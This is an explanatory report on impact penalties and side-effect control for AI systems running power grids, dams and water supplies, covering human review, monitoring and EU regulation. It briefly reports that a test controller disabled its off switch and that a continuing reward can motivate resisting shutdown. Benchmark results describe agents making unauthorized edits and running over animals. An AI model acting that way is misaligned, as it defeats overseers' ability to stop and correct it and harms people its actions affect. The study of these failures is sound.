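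The proof requires a known action that causes no loss in any situation, and the overseers must score every other action differently from it. The software must also receive data on each loss. Short delays and random errors in that data weaken the bound only temporarily, but consistent underreporting can keep the true rate of harm above the target permanently.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is a poor fit for very rare catastrophes, because it controls only a long-run average. The update rule lowers λ after every harmless action, so the controller takes more risks after a long quiet period, which is the wrong response if a once-in-a-decade storm comes next.

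A simulation compared the method with a fixed penalty. In it, a controller crosses a grid inhabited by eight species, and animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The rates of harmful steps were nearly the same (22.9% with calibration and 22.5% without), but the calibrated controller earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed penalty. Its rate of harm also varied much less between runs.

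In two sample runs of 70 steps, the calibrated controller caused more harm in total than the fixed penalty (116 compared with 107). It caused less in summer (61 compared with 88) but more in winter (55 compared with 19). These are only two runs, and the calibrated controller explored more of the grid in winter, but they show that controlling how often harm occurs doesn't control how much occurs. The paper also reports tests of language-model agents. In a coding test with a 5% target, the rate of sabotaged code was 5.0%.

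### Learning harms from feedback

An alternative to penalizing all change is to let people point out the changes they dislike. This would suit people like the facility managers in the commercial cooling tests, who couldn't list every rule in advance.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, describe a controller that learns a separate penalty for side effects in three steps:

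1. It collects feedback on its actions, or explores in a simulator that reports harm.
2. A statistical model uses the feedback to predict the penalty in situations nobody has judged.
3. The controller plans again, causing as little predicted harm as it can while keeping the loss on its main task within a set allowance, called the slack.

If the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the fastest harmless route takes 23, the controller needs a slack of 3 minutes to avoid all harm. The method caps lost performance rather than harm, the reverse of constrained reinforcement learning, so some harm may remain. The researchers intend it only for side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous.

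The tests used two simulated tasks: pushing a box through a room where it could dirty a rug, and driving past puddles near pedestrians. An "oracle" gave feedback in place of a human. Correcting the controller as it worked needed the fewest examples, but would require constant supervision in real life. Approving or rejecting randomly chosen actions also reduced harm a lot after 500 answers, but that is many questions to ask a person, and each action has to be judged out of context. Demonstrations were less reliable because they gave no information about situations the demonstrator never entered.

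Saisubramanian and colleagues also compared their method with a version of relative reachability, which did poorly. This is weak evidence about the original, because they had to adapt it to use side effects learned from random questions. When they gave the adapted version a perfect model of the side effects, it did much better and sometimes came close to the best possible result.

Impact penalties can discourage good changes along with bad ones. Human feedback avoids this problem, but people can report only the harms they notice, usually after at least one has happened. The feedback method also assumes that each harm appears immediately after the action that caused it, which isn't true of slow damage such as a falling water table.

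The controller's data must also include whatever makes an action harmful. When the researchers removed the type of floor surface from the box-pusher's data, the box-pusher could no longer properly learn to avoid the rug. Similarly, complaints about weak showers would be of little use to the town's pump controller if it had no data on hilltop pressure.

If the controller can't avoid a harm, people may be able to change its surroundings instead. The same paper proposes that a person study the controller's planned routes and make small changes to the surroundings, such as moving the rug, that reduce the damage without blocking the task. The town could install a booster pump for the hill, so that the main pump could stay off at breakfast without leaving anyone short of water.

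## Would an impact penalty work on a grid or a reservoir?

In most tests of impact penalties, the controller could take no action without causing harm, but a dam controller can't because the river keeps flowing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes the same point about a car on a highway, where taking no action would probably cause a crash. It describes designing a safe baseline for continuous control as an open problem that researchers have to solve before such systems can use impact penalties.

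In simulated power grids, programs that did nothing performed worse than programs that acted. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports that a program that never acted kept a grid running for a median of 229 five-minute steps, or about 19 hours. Programs that acted lasted 988 to 1,232 steps, or roughly three to four days. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the program that did nothing came last in every environment.

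### A dam in a storm

Suppose a dam has room for 60 million cubic meters of floodwater, and a storm brings 30 million a day for four days. The gates now release 5 million a day. If nobody adjusts them, the lake fills on the third day, the whole inflow pours over the dam, and 800 homes flood. Opening the gates to 15 million a day from the start keeps every home dry but wastes $40,000 of hydropower.

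Under the inaction baseline, those 800 homes are under water. A controller that opens the gates therefore changes the condition of 800 homes and pays a penalty for each. If w is the cost that the objective puts on a flooded home and β is the penalty for each changed home, the two choices cost:

leave the gates alone: 800 · w

open the gates: 40,000 + 800 · β

The controller opens the gates only if w is at least $50 higher than β. If both are $20,000, it lets the town flood to save the hydropower. If the objective leaves out homes, which is the kind of omission impact penalties are supposed to help with, w is zero and no penalty strength will make the controller open the gates.

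The stepwise baseline has a similar problem. After the storm, "doing nothing" means leaving the gates open while the lake drains, so the penalty discourages closing them to save drinking water.

Counting only losses, as relative reachability does, would remove the penalty for rescuing the town. But it would also remove the penalty for any damage the flood would have done anyway. If the controller opened the gates late and flooded 300 of the 800 homes, it would receive no penalty for them.

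### Three other baselines

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe, though they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. This should be easier for dams and grids because they already have operators, manuals and conventional controllers. Suppose the present operators would release 12 million cubic meters a day in the invented storm. The lake would then fill on the fourth day and flood 100 homes on the lowest street.

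| Baseline | Result in the storm | What the penalty preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 800 homes flood | A flood nobody wants |
| Present human operation | 100 homes flood | Present service, including the low street's floods |
| Certified conventional controller | No homes flood | Its limits and priorities, including their omissions |
| Always asking the duty engineer | Depends on the answers | The engineer's judgment and blind spots |

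The way people run the system now is a sensible baseline for those who are well served, because the controller would be penalized for making their service worse. It is much less useful for people who are badly served. If the hundred homes on the hill have had weak showers for years, a penalty on all changes would discourage restoring their water pressure. A penalty on losses alone would neither discourage nor encourage the repair, so someone would still have to include the hill's pressure in the objective or a constraint.

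Engineers also have to decide how to measure distance from the operators' behavior. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, tested penalties for departing from a reference policy in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control. Comparing the situations that each policy led to worked better than comparing individual actions. Comparing actions can miss effects that build up over time. If a dam's operators would release 100 cubic meters a second and the controller releases 95, each action differs by only 5%, but after ten days the reservoir holds 4.3 million cubic meters more.

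A conventional controller is easier to use as a baseline because software can simulate its choices at every step. Yang and colleagues' pump controller already measures its risk against a trusted controller, although it limits only the listed risks, not change in general. But a conventional controller's certification covers only what the certifiers tested. On a grid, using such a controller as the baseline would preserve the old penalty prices along with the safe line flows.

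*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy to compare an agent's performance with that of an agent that hands every decision to a human. Software that acts every five minutes would need 288 answers a day from an engineer, so in practice it would have to predict most of them. Its predictions would probably be worst in rare storms, when the engineer's answer matters most.

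The conventional controller seems the best of the three for emergencies, because it produces an output even in conditions no operator has faced. It would need separate minimums for people the present rules serve badly.

### Grading the damage

Marklund and colleagues propose two reference values for judging how badly an agent has done. The *baseline value* is how well things would go, on average, if nobody deployed the agent. This is different from deploying an agent that stands still, because without the agent, engineers would still be operating the gates. The *orthogonal value* is how well things would go if the state of the world had nothing to do with what people want, as if someone had set every valve in town at random. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

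V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value)

In one of their examples, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

Unlike a plain comparison with the baseline, this scale distinguishes a broken vase from a ruined city. But it can still hide harm to a small group. Suppose a town of 2,000 homes scores 100 when every home has water and 0 when none does. Cutting off 100 homes lowers the score to 95, a degree of only 0.05. The definition also assumes that the score already includes people's preferences, so it misses any need the score leaves out.

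### Undoing, good changes and tuning

Offsetting is usually good if it reverses a step taken along the way and bad if it reverses the purpose of the task. Krakovna and colleagues proposed discouraging only the bad kind by continuing the reward for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no end point, and running a grid is one of them. A continuing reward also gives the controller a reason to resist shutdown.

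They suggest mapping which changes follow from completing the task and exempting those from the penalty. That looks feasible for a reservoir. If the task is to save water for summer, engineers can exempt changes in the lake's level and still penalize changes in the river downstream. On a grid, operators often want changes undone. Marchesini and colleagues explain that operators prefer the original layout in normal conditions, and their "return to normal" rule restores one substation at a time, starting with the most altered.

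Impact penalties usually account for delayed effects by simulating one action followed by doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues compare this to letting an agent jump without planning its landing. At a dam, the simulation would open the gates and never close them, which makes any release look disastrous. Letting the controller follow its own plan in the simulation, as they suggest, would fix this.

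A harder problem is that an impact penalty treats good and bad changes alike. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller could choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless waste, such as oxygen. Making the penalty larger or smaller doesn't fix this, because the measure doesn't distinguish toxic waste from harmless waste.

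One reply is to penalize only harmful changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does this by averaging only the reductions in a set of value estimates. In Turner and colleagues' tests, a controller with a penalty that counted only losses disabled its off switch. A power company could protect the switch with separate hardware.

The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a loss. A lower river is bad for a fishery but good for someone with a flooded cellar. Engineers could measure losses in water pressure on hilltops and in power to clinics, but they would then be listing the needs themselves, and the penalty would lose much of its advantage over an ordinary constraint.

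Tuning the penalty's strength is difficult because the useful range can be narrow. In the earlier well example, the controller pumped slowly only when the strength was between 1 and 14. An engineer who started at 30 and lowered it in steps of 15 would go from a pump that never runs to one that runs too fast. Smaller steps would help, if engineers test them in a simulator. Engineers could also set a limit on total impact and have training adjust the strength to meet it.

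Lindner and colleagues' most useful suggestion for a control room is to treat a high penalty as a signal to ask a person. The penalty's exact strength then matters less, and an engineer gets far fewer than 288 questions a day, but someone has to answer before the reservoir fills.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Language-model agents are entering grid operations through tools such as CAISO's outage reviewer. An engineer can describe a penalty to them in words, without retraining the model. Recent tests show that success rates alone aren't enough to judge these agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks. In 12.8% of the runs that met the goal, the agent also made changes the user had not authorized. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, calls this "harmful success" and warns that a finished task may reassure users and keep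 them from noticing the damage.

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) tested a penalty directly in *The Helpful Agent Problem*. Two agents worked on separate tasks in shared software. One needed a change to a file that the other owned, and the reviewer who normally handled such requests was unavailable. The owner could make the change anyway, which the researchers call a favor. In every task in this test, the obvious change broke a service belonging to an absent team, while a more careful change harmed nobody. For example, the owner could raise a limit for all users or add a separate limit for the one service that needed it.

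The test used one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in 20 runs of ten tasks for each condition. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Favors that caused harm | Tasks with a harmful favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34% |
| Harm penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17% |
| Feedback listing the edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21% |
| Feedback identifying the code at fault | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18% |

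The penalty halved the share of tasks with a harmful favor. Most of the improvement came from safer changes, since the drop in favors alone would have reduced that share only to about 31%. But the penalty also discouraged some harmless help. In one case, an agent made a safe change without the penalty, but with it only endorsed the same proposal without making the change. Feedback reduced harm nearly as much, and agents helped more often than they did with the penalty. This comparison doesn't fully separate the two approaches, because agents in the penalty condition also received repeated feedback about harm.

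In a separate test, Choudhury and colleagues told agents to edit only what their own tasks required. The agents stopped doing favors entirely, but they also failed every task that needed one.

These results are encouraging for penalties on a named harm. They are less informative about a penalty on all change, which would have to work without anyone identifying the absent team. The researchers were also able to measure harm by reversing an edit and rerunning the software's tests. Nobody can rerun a flood, so a dam controller would need a simulator to make that comparison.

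*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do about a harm that their task never mentions. A language model directs two tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocks the route, the game pauses and the model chooses between driving over it, which uses no extra fuel, and swerving, which usually uses 2 extra units. Hitting a rock uses 10 units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so the models could take fuel use into account.

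The instructions listed morality among three scoring criteria but didn't define it or mention animals. Nine models each worked 30 shifts and ran over between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals they met. Without the morality criterion, the rate was above 84% for all eight models with comparable results. Adding four lines about how the tractor works raised the rate from about 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from about 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers told two models in the instructions that the treatment of animals counted toward the score, the rate fell below 1% in both.

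The percentages probably don't transfer to infrastructure. A model that drives over a boar in a game might be very careful with a hospital, and developers have released stronger models since these tests ran in July. The effect of how the instructions are worded is more relevant, because a control-room agent's instructions would be mostly operating procedures. Telling it to "act morally" seems to protect less well than naming the harm.

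HarvestBench is also easier than real operations in one respect, because the game stops and points out the animal, while dispatch software doesn't stop to describe each household that may lose power. In the game, the morality criterion didn't significantly reduce theft of a neighbor's corn, which was never presented as a separate choice.

### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a test, in power or water control, of an impact penalty that measures harm to people. The closest work penalizes changes to the grid itself. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues, 2025) describes controllers trained to limit line loading, departures from the default layout, and the number of switching actions. With up to four random line failures a day, these controllers kept a small simulated grid running for 90% of a week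 on average, compared with 66% for controllers trained on line loading alone.

The result is promising, but the grid had only five substations and the test used two scenarios. The researchers also picked the longest-lasting of several multi-objective controllers in each run, which may explain part of the gain. Their two penalties, one on each action and one on the resulting change to the grid, sometimes conflicted because a controller that switched less often could leave the grid in an altered layout for longer.

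Other studies have similar aims. *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) counts switching actions on a grid with 1,659 substations. *AI-Driven Stabilization in Power Grids through Controlling Line Admittances* (2026) adds a tiny reward to discourage interventions that have no effect. These measures can reduce wear and unnecessary work, but they don't show who loses power.

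Marchesini and colleagues' simulator would be a good starting point for a proper test. A run currently ends when demand goes unmet, so researchers would first have to let it continue and record which customers lose power. They could then:

1. Attach homes, clinics and water pumps to the simulated grid, including one neighborhood that present operation serves badly. Leave these needs out of every controller's objective, constraints and penalty.
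2. Compare controllers that have no penalty, wider safety margins, or an impact penalty with each of the four baselines.
3. Choose the penalty strengths without looking at the hidden harms, then test the controllers on new weather and equipment failures.
4. Compare the hidden harms at equal operating cost, with separate results for the worst-served neighborhood and for rare emergencies.

Learned controllers still struggle on larger grids, so the test should also include conventional dispatch with a penalty for departing from a reference schedule. A reservoir version of the test could build on *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trained release rules in a simulator based on real data. That version would also need a better model of downstream flood damage, which the paper lists as future work.

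The comparison with wider safety margins matters most. A utility would have good reason to try an impact penalty in shadow mode if it prevents more hidden harm than wider margins that cost the same. If the penalty helps only by making the controller act less, a simple limit on the size of each action would work as well and be much easier to inspect.

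## How do operators check for harmful side effects?

Guidance for utilities recommends giving authority to new software in stages and testing the software at each stage. Nine agencies in seven countries backed one version, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Operational technology means the systems that run physical equipment such as dams and treatment plants. At each step from purchase to retirement, operators can find some side effects but may miss others.

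| Step | Side effects it can reveal | Side effects it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on past data | Harm under conditions already on record | Harm that the old way of operating never caused |
| Simulator | Harm in rare storms and equipment failures | Harm to needs the simulator leaves out |
| Shadow mode | Harm that staff can foresee from a recommendation | Effects that people notice only when they feel them |
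| Limited authority | Noise, weak showers and other effects on a few people | Harm that is slow or appears only at full scale |
| Monitoring | Sudden changes in the tool's behavior | Harm that has been there since the first day |
| Withdrawal | Harm that stops when the tool does | Damage that outlasts the tool |

### Scoring the risk before purchase

Before buying a tool, a utility can estimate what would happen if the tool failed. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) presents Idaho National Laboratory's method. Staff score a proposed use from 0 (no impact) to 5 (high impact) in nine categories: lost service, length of outages, safety, equipment damage, privacy, lost data, cost, reliability statistics and reputation. A total of 15 or less counts as low risk, 16 to 30 as medium, and 31 to 45 as high.

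Adding up the scores can hide a danger to life. A tool whose failure could kill someone but do little other harm might score 5 for safety and 0 for everything else. Its total of 5 counts as low risk, and the workbook requires deeper analysis only for medium and high risks. A separate catalog in the workbook may reveal the danger. For instance, it puts wildfire prediction in the second-highest of four consequence levels, partly because an unnecessary power shutoff endangers medically vulnerable people. It would be simpler to treat any safety score of 5 as high risk, whatever the total.

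The method has a larger gap for side effects, because its questions cover only what happens if a tool is unavailable, inaccurate or slow. The town's first pump schedule had none of these problems, so a team could answer every question without mentioning the schedule's effect on the hill.

The workbook follows an unnamed utility that wanted to use AI to plan maintenance shutdowns at its power plants. The review found that the necessary records were scattered across several systems in inconsistent formats, and that company agreements didn't allow the ChatGPT-based approach the team had planned. The team switched to an approved Microsoft service and completed a proof of concept on schedule. These findings probably saved the project, but they concern whether the tool would work, and the account ends before the tool could affect any customers.

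### From replay to limited authority

In a replay, engineers feed a tool data from past days and compare its choices with what staff did. The forecast-based water releases at Lake Mendocino are one of the better-documented examples of staged adoption, from simulations of past weather to trials to permanent use. In the simulations, total flood damage along the river barely changed, so Jasperse and colleagues found the extra damage on some stretches only because they scored each stretch separately.

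Replay is less informative when a tool would have changed what happened next. If the town's staff always ran the pump at breakfast, the records contain no morning with the pump off. Engineers can calculate the electricity bill for such a morning from past prices, but they need a model to estimate the pressure on the hill.

CISA recommends starting with simple simulations, which engineers can repeat quickly, and then adding real control hardware before testing on the live system. Simulated controllers can speed up this work when engineers don't need to model physical effects, such as when they check that commands arrive on time. A test for low water pressure also needs a model of the pipes, and engineers who left the hill out of the objective may well leave it out of the simulator too.

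In shadow mode, an operator who knows the town may notice that the recommended schedule would leave the pump off at breakfast. But nobody carries out the recommendation, so no resident has a weak shower and calls to complain.

A clean trial also proves less than it seems to. If a tool makes n independent recommendations and none of them is harmful, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about

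3 / n

at the usual 95% confidence level. A tool that acts every five minutes makes 8,640 recommendations in 30 days. Even if all of them were harmless, the tool could still make about 36 harmful recommendations a year. The real uncertainty is larger, because recommendations made five minutes apart are not independent and a trial in April includes no heat waves.

When the tool has limited authority, it controls a few pumps or a single building, and its decisions affect people. Luo and colleagues alternated days between their learned controller and the conventional one, which helps separate the tool's effects from the weather's. If residents complained about noisy cooling towers only on days when the learned controller was running, it would be the likely cause.

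A small trial can miss harm that depends on scale. In northern Virginia, for example, the problem arose because many data centers switched to backup power at once. A short trial can also miss slow harm, such as a water table that takes years to fall.

### Can a person catch what the tool misses?

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI in grid operations recommends that operators make the final decision. A person may notice that a hospital is affected when a model registers only a generic limit violation, which is a good reason to keep people involved. But NERC also warns that operators can end up clicking "approve" out of habit.

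Experiments in other fields support that warning. Psychologists call people's tendency to trust a machine's advice over other evidence *automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

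Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
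| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Neither experiment took place in a control room, where operators work in teams and can check other instruments, but grid operators would probably be affected too. CISA warns that people who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skill to run equipment without it. Operators who lost that skill would have less of the experience that partly protected the best radiologists.

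CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a study by an international association of power engineers, similarly warns that less human oversight can weaken people's understanding of what AI-driven decisions do. The warning is based on experience in financial markets. For the study, CIGRE also surveyed 109 people in 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. The survey identified where organizations used or were considering AI and what stood in the way, but it doesn't show how often reviewers miss mistakes.

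Reviewers may also have too little time. CAISO's analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing each day of outages. If that covers all of the roughly 700 daily requests, each request gets about three and a half minutes. CAISO's AI tool can save time only if people spend less than that on a request or skip some of the requests it doesn't flag. ERCOT lists faster decisions in critical moments as a benefit of machine-learning advice, but operators also have the least time to question the advice in those moments.

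False alarms add to the problem. CISA advises operators to know how a tool's false positives compare with the number of real problems. Suppose 5 of 500 daily requests have a serious problem, and the tool flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 29 requests a day, of which only four or five are serious. Reviewers will soon learn that most flags are wrong. About one serious problem every two days would also reach them without a flag.

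A utility could test its reviewers by planting known bad recommendations in a training simulator and counting how many they approve. Without such a test, an approval rate of 99% could mean that the tool is excellent or that reviewers have stopped reading its recommendations. The utility could also have reviewers judge a sample of requests before they see the tool's answer.

### Monitoring and audit logs

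Once a tool is in daily use, a utility can monitor the tool itself. In CISA's example, a model recommends when to shut equipment down for maintenance. A statistical check flags unusual recommendations, a dashboard shows the results to staff, and a log records the time, inputs and outputs. This is a good way to catch drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the model's training data.

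The same check can miss a steady harm. If pressure on the hill has dropped to 12 meters every morning since the tool was installed, 12 meters is the normal value and no alarm sounds. The utility needs to compare current pressure with readings from before the installation, or with a fixed minimum such as the town's standard of 20 meters.

A log helps investigators work out why the hill lost pressure on a particular morning. The pump optimizer's log should record the electricity price, the penalty, the predicted pressure and the schedules the optimizer rejected. An investigator could then see that the optimizer had accepted a small penalty to avoid a larger electricity cost, and could rerun it with a higher penalty to see if the pump stays on.

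This is harder with learned models. If the utility has kept the exact version of a neural network, an investigator can usually reproduce its output, but the log won't show why the model produced it. CISA calls it an open question whether current methods for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial control. Language models usually include some randomness, so the same question can produce a different answer later, and operators have to log the original one.

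Many utilities may lack such records. The expert Wilden spoke to in October 2026 said that most could not reconstruct an AI system's decisions, but this was one person's judgment, not a survey result. The article also reports that outputs nobody can audit are limiting wider use of AI, so some utilities may be avoiding it for this reason.

An article in Utility Dive makes a similar argument about security software. In its example, a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day and an AI tool reduces them to 500. The article argues that most utilities couldn't explain why the tool dismissed the other 9,500. A log of grid or water decisions likewise needs to include the options the optimizer rejected, because the schedule that would have protected the hill is among them.

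### Withdrawing a tool

CISA recommends setting thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. Jones and colleagues ask who has the authority to disable a tool, and whether operators can take over without restarting the system. Wills, in *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants*, adds that operators should know how to check a tool's output against other sensors and how to keep working if it fails. These preparations are useful only if staff still practice running the equipment themselves.

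The threshold operators choose determines which harms lead them to withdraw the AI. A threshold on hilltop pressure would return control to the old rules on the first morning, but one on forecast accuracy would not be triggered on an ordinary day, because the demand forecast was right.

Withdrawing the tool also tests whether it caused the harm. If water pressure on the hill recovers under the old rules, the tool probably caused the drop. But the old system can harm people too. If a town had always left its pump off at breakfast, going back to the old rules would not help. Jones and colleagues include an optional set of questions about the risks of continuing without AI.

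### Measuring harm outside the control room

The outcome that power companies most often measure for their customers is the outage. A standard statistic, SAIDI, is the average number of minutes each customer spends without power in a year:

SAIDI = Σ (customers cut off × minutes off) / total customers

If 100 of a utility's 100,000 customers lose power for ten hours, SAIDI (the average outage minutes per customer) rises by 0.6 minutes, the same as if 10,000 customers lost power for six minutes. The ten-hour outage is much more dangerous for someone on home oxygen. The nine scores in Jones and colleagues' method include the effect on SAIDI, but none of them shows which district or group is affected.

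Public bodies and water companies collect more specific data. The US health department's emPOWER map shows how many Medicare patients in each ZIP code rely on electric medical equipment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tracks emergency-room visits for heat illness by region. In England, water companies have long kept registers of properties with low water pressure. They all gather this data for emergency planning, public health and service standards, not to evaluate an optimizer. To find a side effect, a utility would have to match the data with its log of decisions, but regional heat-illness figures are too coarse to show the effect of switching off one feeder.

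Some companies already have the sensors they need. Smart thermostats measure room temperature, but during Xcel's thermostat lockout, the reports of very hot homes came from customers. A company running such a program could use the thermostat readings to find homes that are becoming dangerously hot.

Complaints are another easily obtained source of evidence, if the utility sorts them by district. Suppose a town's 2,000 homes normally make 60 complaints about water in three months, three of them from the hundred homes on the hill. If a new pump schedule raises the hill's number to nine and complaints elsewhere stay the same, the town's total rises only to 66, an increase the utility could easily overlook.

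| Area | Usual complaints in three months | With the new schedule | Chance of a count at least this high with no real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole town | 60 | 66 | About 24% |
| Hill | 3 | 9 | About 0.4% |

The increase looks like ordinary variation in the town's total, but it is strong evidence of a change when the hill is counted separately. A utility that checks many districts will find a few high counts by chance, so it should follow up with a visit or a gauge reading before concluding that the schedule is the cause.

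Complaint counts also miss affected people who don't contact the utility. Tenants may call their landlord instead, and people who have had weak showers for years may have given up calling. A pressure gauge on the hill avoids this bias. Installing one before the trial begins would also give the town a record of normal pressure for comparison.

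## What do regulators require and inspect?

Many US states require a pressure of at least 20 pounds per square inch, or about 14 meters of head, throughout a water system. The hundred homes on the hill have only 12 meters at breakfast, so the utility would be breaking that rule whether a person, a timer or a neural network had turned off the pump. In England, water companies owe customers a payment for low pressure only if it repeatedly drops below 7 meters, so the same homes would not qualify.

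Most of the law that protects people from a badly run grid or water system sets a required result, and officials check that result without looking at the software. A few older rules also cover the objective being optimized. Newer AI rules cover the software itself, but the strictest ones apply mainly to tools whose purpose is safety.

### Rules that apply to any software

| Rule | What officials examine | Do they examine the objective? |
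|---|---|---|
| Grid reliability standards | Operating limits, emergency plans and records | No |
| Electricity market rules | Prices and penalties, including some in the dispatch formula | Partly |
| Drinking-water rules | Contaminants, disinfectant and often pressure | No |
| Flood manuals for dams | Priorities and rules for releasing water | Yes |
| Pollution permits | Emissions and hours of operation | No |
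| Environmental impact assessment | Predicted effects of a project or public plan | Sometimes |

NERC's reliability standards become mandatory in the United States once federal regulators approve them, and auditors regularly check operators' compliance. One standard, which concerns software, requires operators to have a procedure for checking the quality of their real-time analysis. These checks can reveal an inaccurate model, but not a penalty price that leads the software to cut off power to the wrong people.

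The standards also put the grid first. An operator who exceeds an interconnection reliability operating limit must get back under it within 30 minutes, and may cut off customers to do so. The New Orleans blackout was therefore a way to comply with this kind of limit. Since the 2021 Texas blackout, NERC has required that emergency plans keep load shedding away from critical loads as far as possible. But in that standard, critical loads are those the grid itself needs, such as gas compressors. States and utilities decide how to protect hospitals.

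Federal regulators see more of the objective when they review market rules. For example, MISO needed their approval to raise its value of lost load to $10,000. In such cases, regulators must legally decide whether a rate is "just and reasonable", so they review the number mostly as a price and give less attention to its effect on who loses power.

Flood manuals are the clearest case of officials approving the decision rule itself. The manual for Brisbane's dams ranked homes above rural bridges, and anyone could read it before the storm. Routine dam-safety inspections instead check whether the wall is sound and the gates work.

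A pollution permit limits what comes out of a smokestack, regardless of why the plant is running. Software could move data-center work toward coal plants upwind of a city while every plant stayed within its permit. An environmental impact assessment can catch such effects in advance because it compares the consequences of several options. The federal assessment for the Colorado River, for example, covered the operating rules for its reservoirs. But a utility usually doesn't need an assessment to change a weight in its software.

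### The "safety component" test in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A law firm's briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), lists three conditions that infrastructure software must meet to count as high-risk:

1. Its intended use is as a "safety component".
2. That use is in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or a water, gas, heating or electricity supply.
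3. The organization using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU law.

Because of the third condition, the same program could be high-risk at a national grid company but not at a small-town utility.

The first condition is the hardest to apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret it with practical examples. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous situation, limiting the harm, or supervising another safety system. Software that only improves performance, efficiency or cost doesn't qualify.

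The Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, and took comments until June 23. It appears not to have published a final version by early December, and another law firm's analysis, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), says there is no formal timetable for one. Even a final version would not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge.

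The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect six days before that date, postponed them. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products. McCann FitzGerald explain that stand-alone systems already in use by the 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make their existing systems comply by August 2, 2030. A private utility that installs a stand-alone system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore avoid these duties for as long as the system runs.

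### Does a dangerous failure make software a safety component?

According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, a system can qualify as a safety component in two ways. It can be meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or it can have some other purpose but endanger people or property if it fails. A grid optimizer could easily fit the second description, which seems to contradict the exclusion for software that only optimizes.

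The two accounts concern different parts of the draft. The second route appears in the part on regulated products, such as lifts and gas appliances. Even that part excludes systems meant for comfort, convenience or optimization if their failure is unlikely to endanger health and safety, according to Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*. A separate part covers infrastructure and requires direct protection.

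In one of the European Commission's draft examples, an AI system supervised by a person forecasts grid imbalances, for instance every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead operators and traders, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply. It still classifies the system as not high-risk because it sees no direct link between the system and the potential harm.

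In another example, however, the Commission counts a traffic control system that communicates with road users as high-risk, partly because a malfunction could cause accidents or delay ambulances. The best reading of the infrastructure part is therefore that a dangerous failure counts if it harms people directly, but not if the harm reaches them through markets, operators or other equipment. A court could disagree, because the Act uses one definition of "safety component" throughout, and that definition includes the consequences of failure.

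Some of the draft's distinctions are very fine. For example, software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for a human operator to check. CAISO's outage-review software, which flags anomalies for staff, resembles both descriptions.

### A dispatch optimizer and a traffic light

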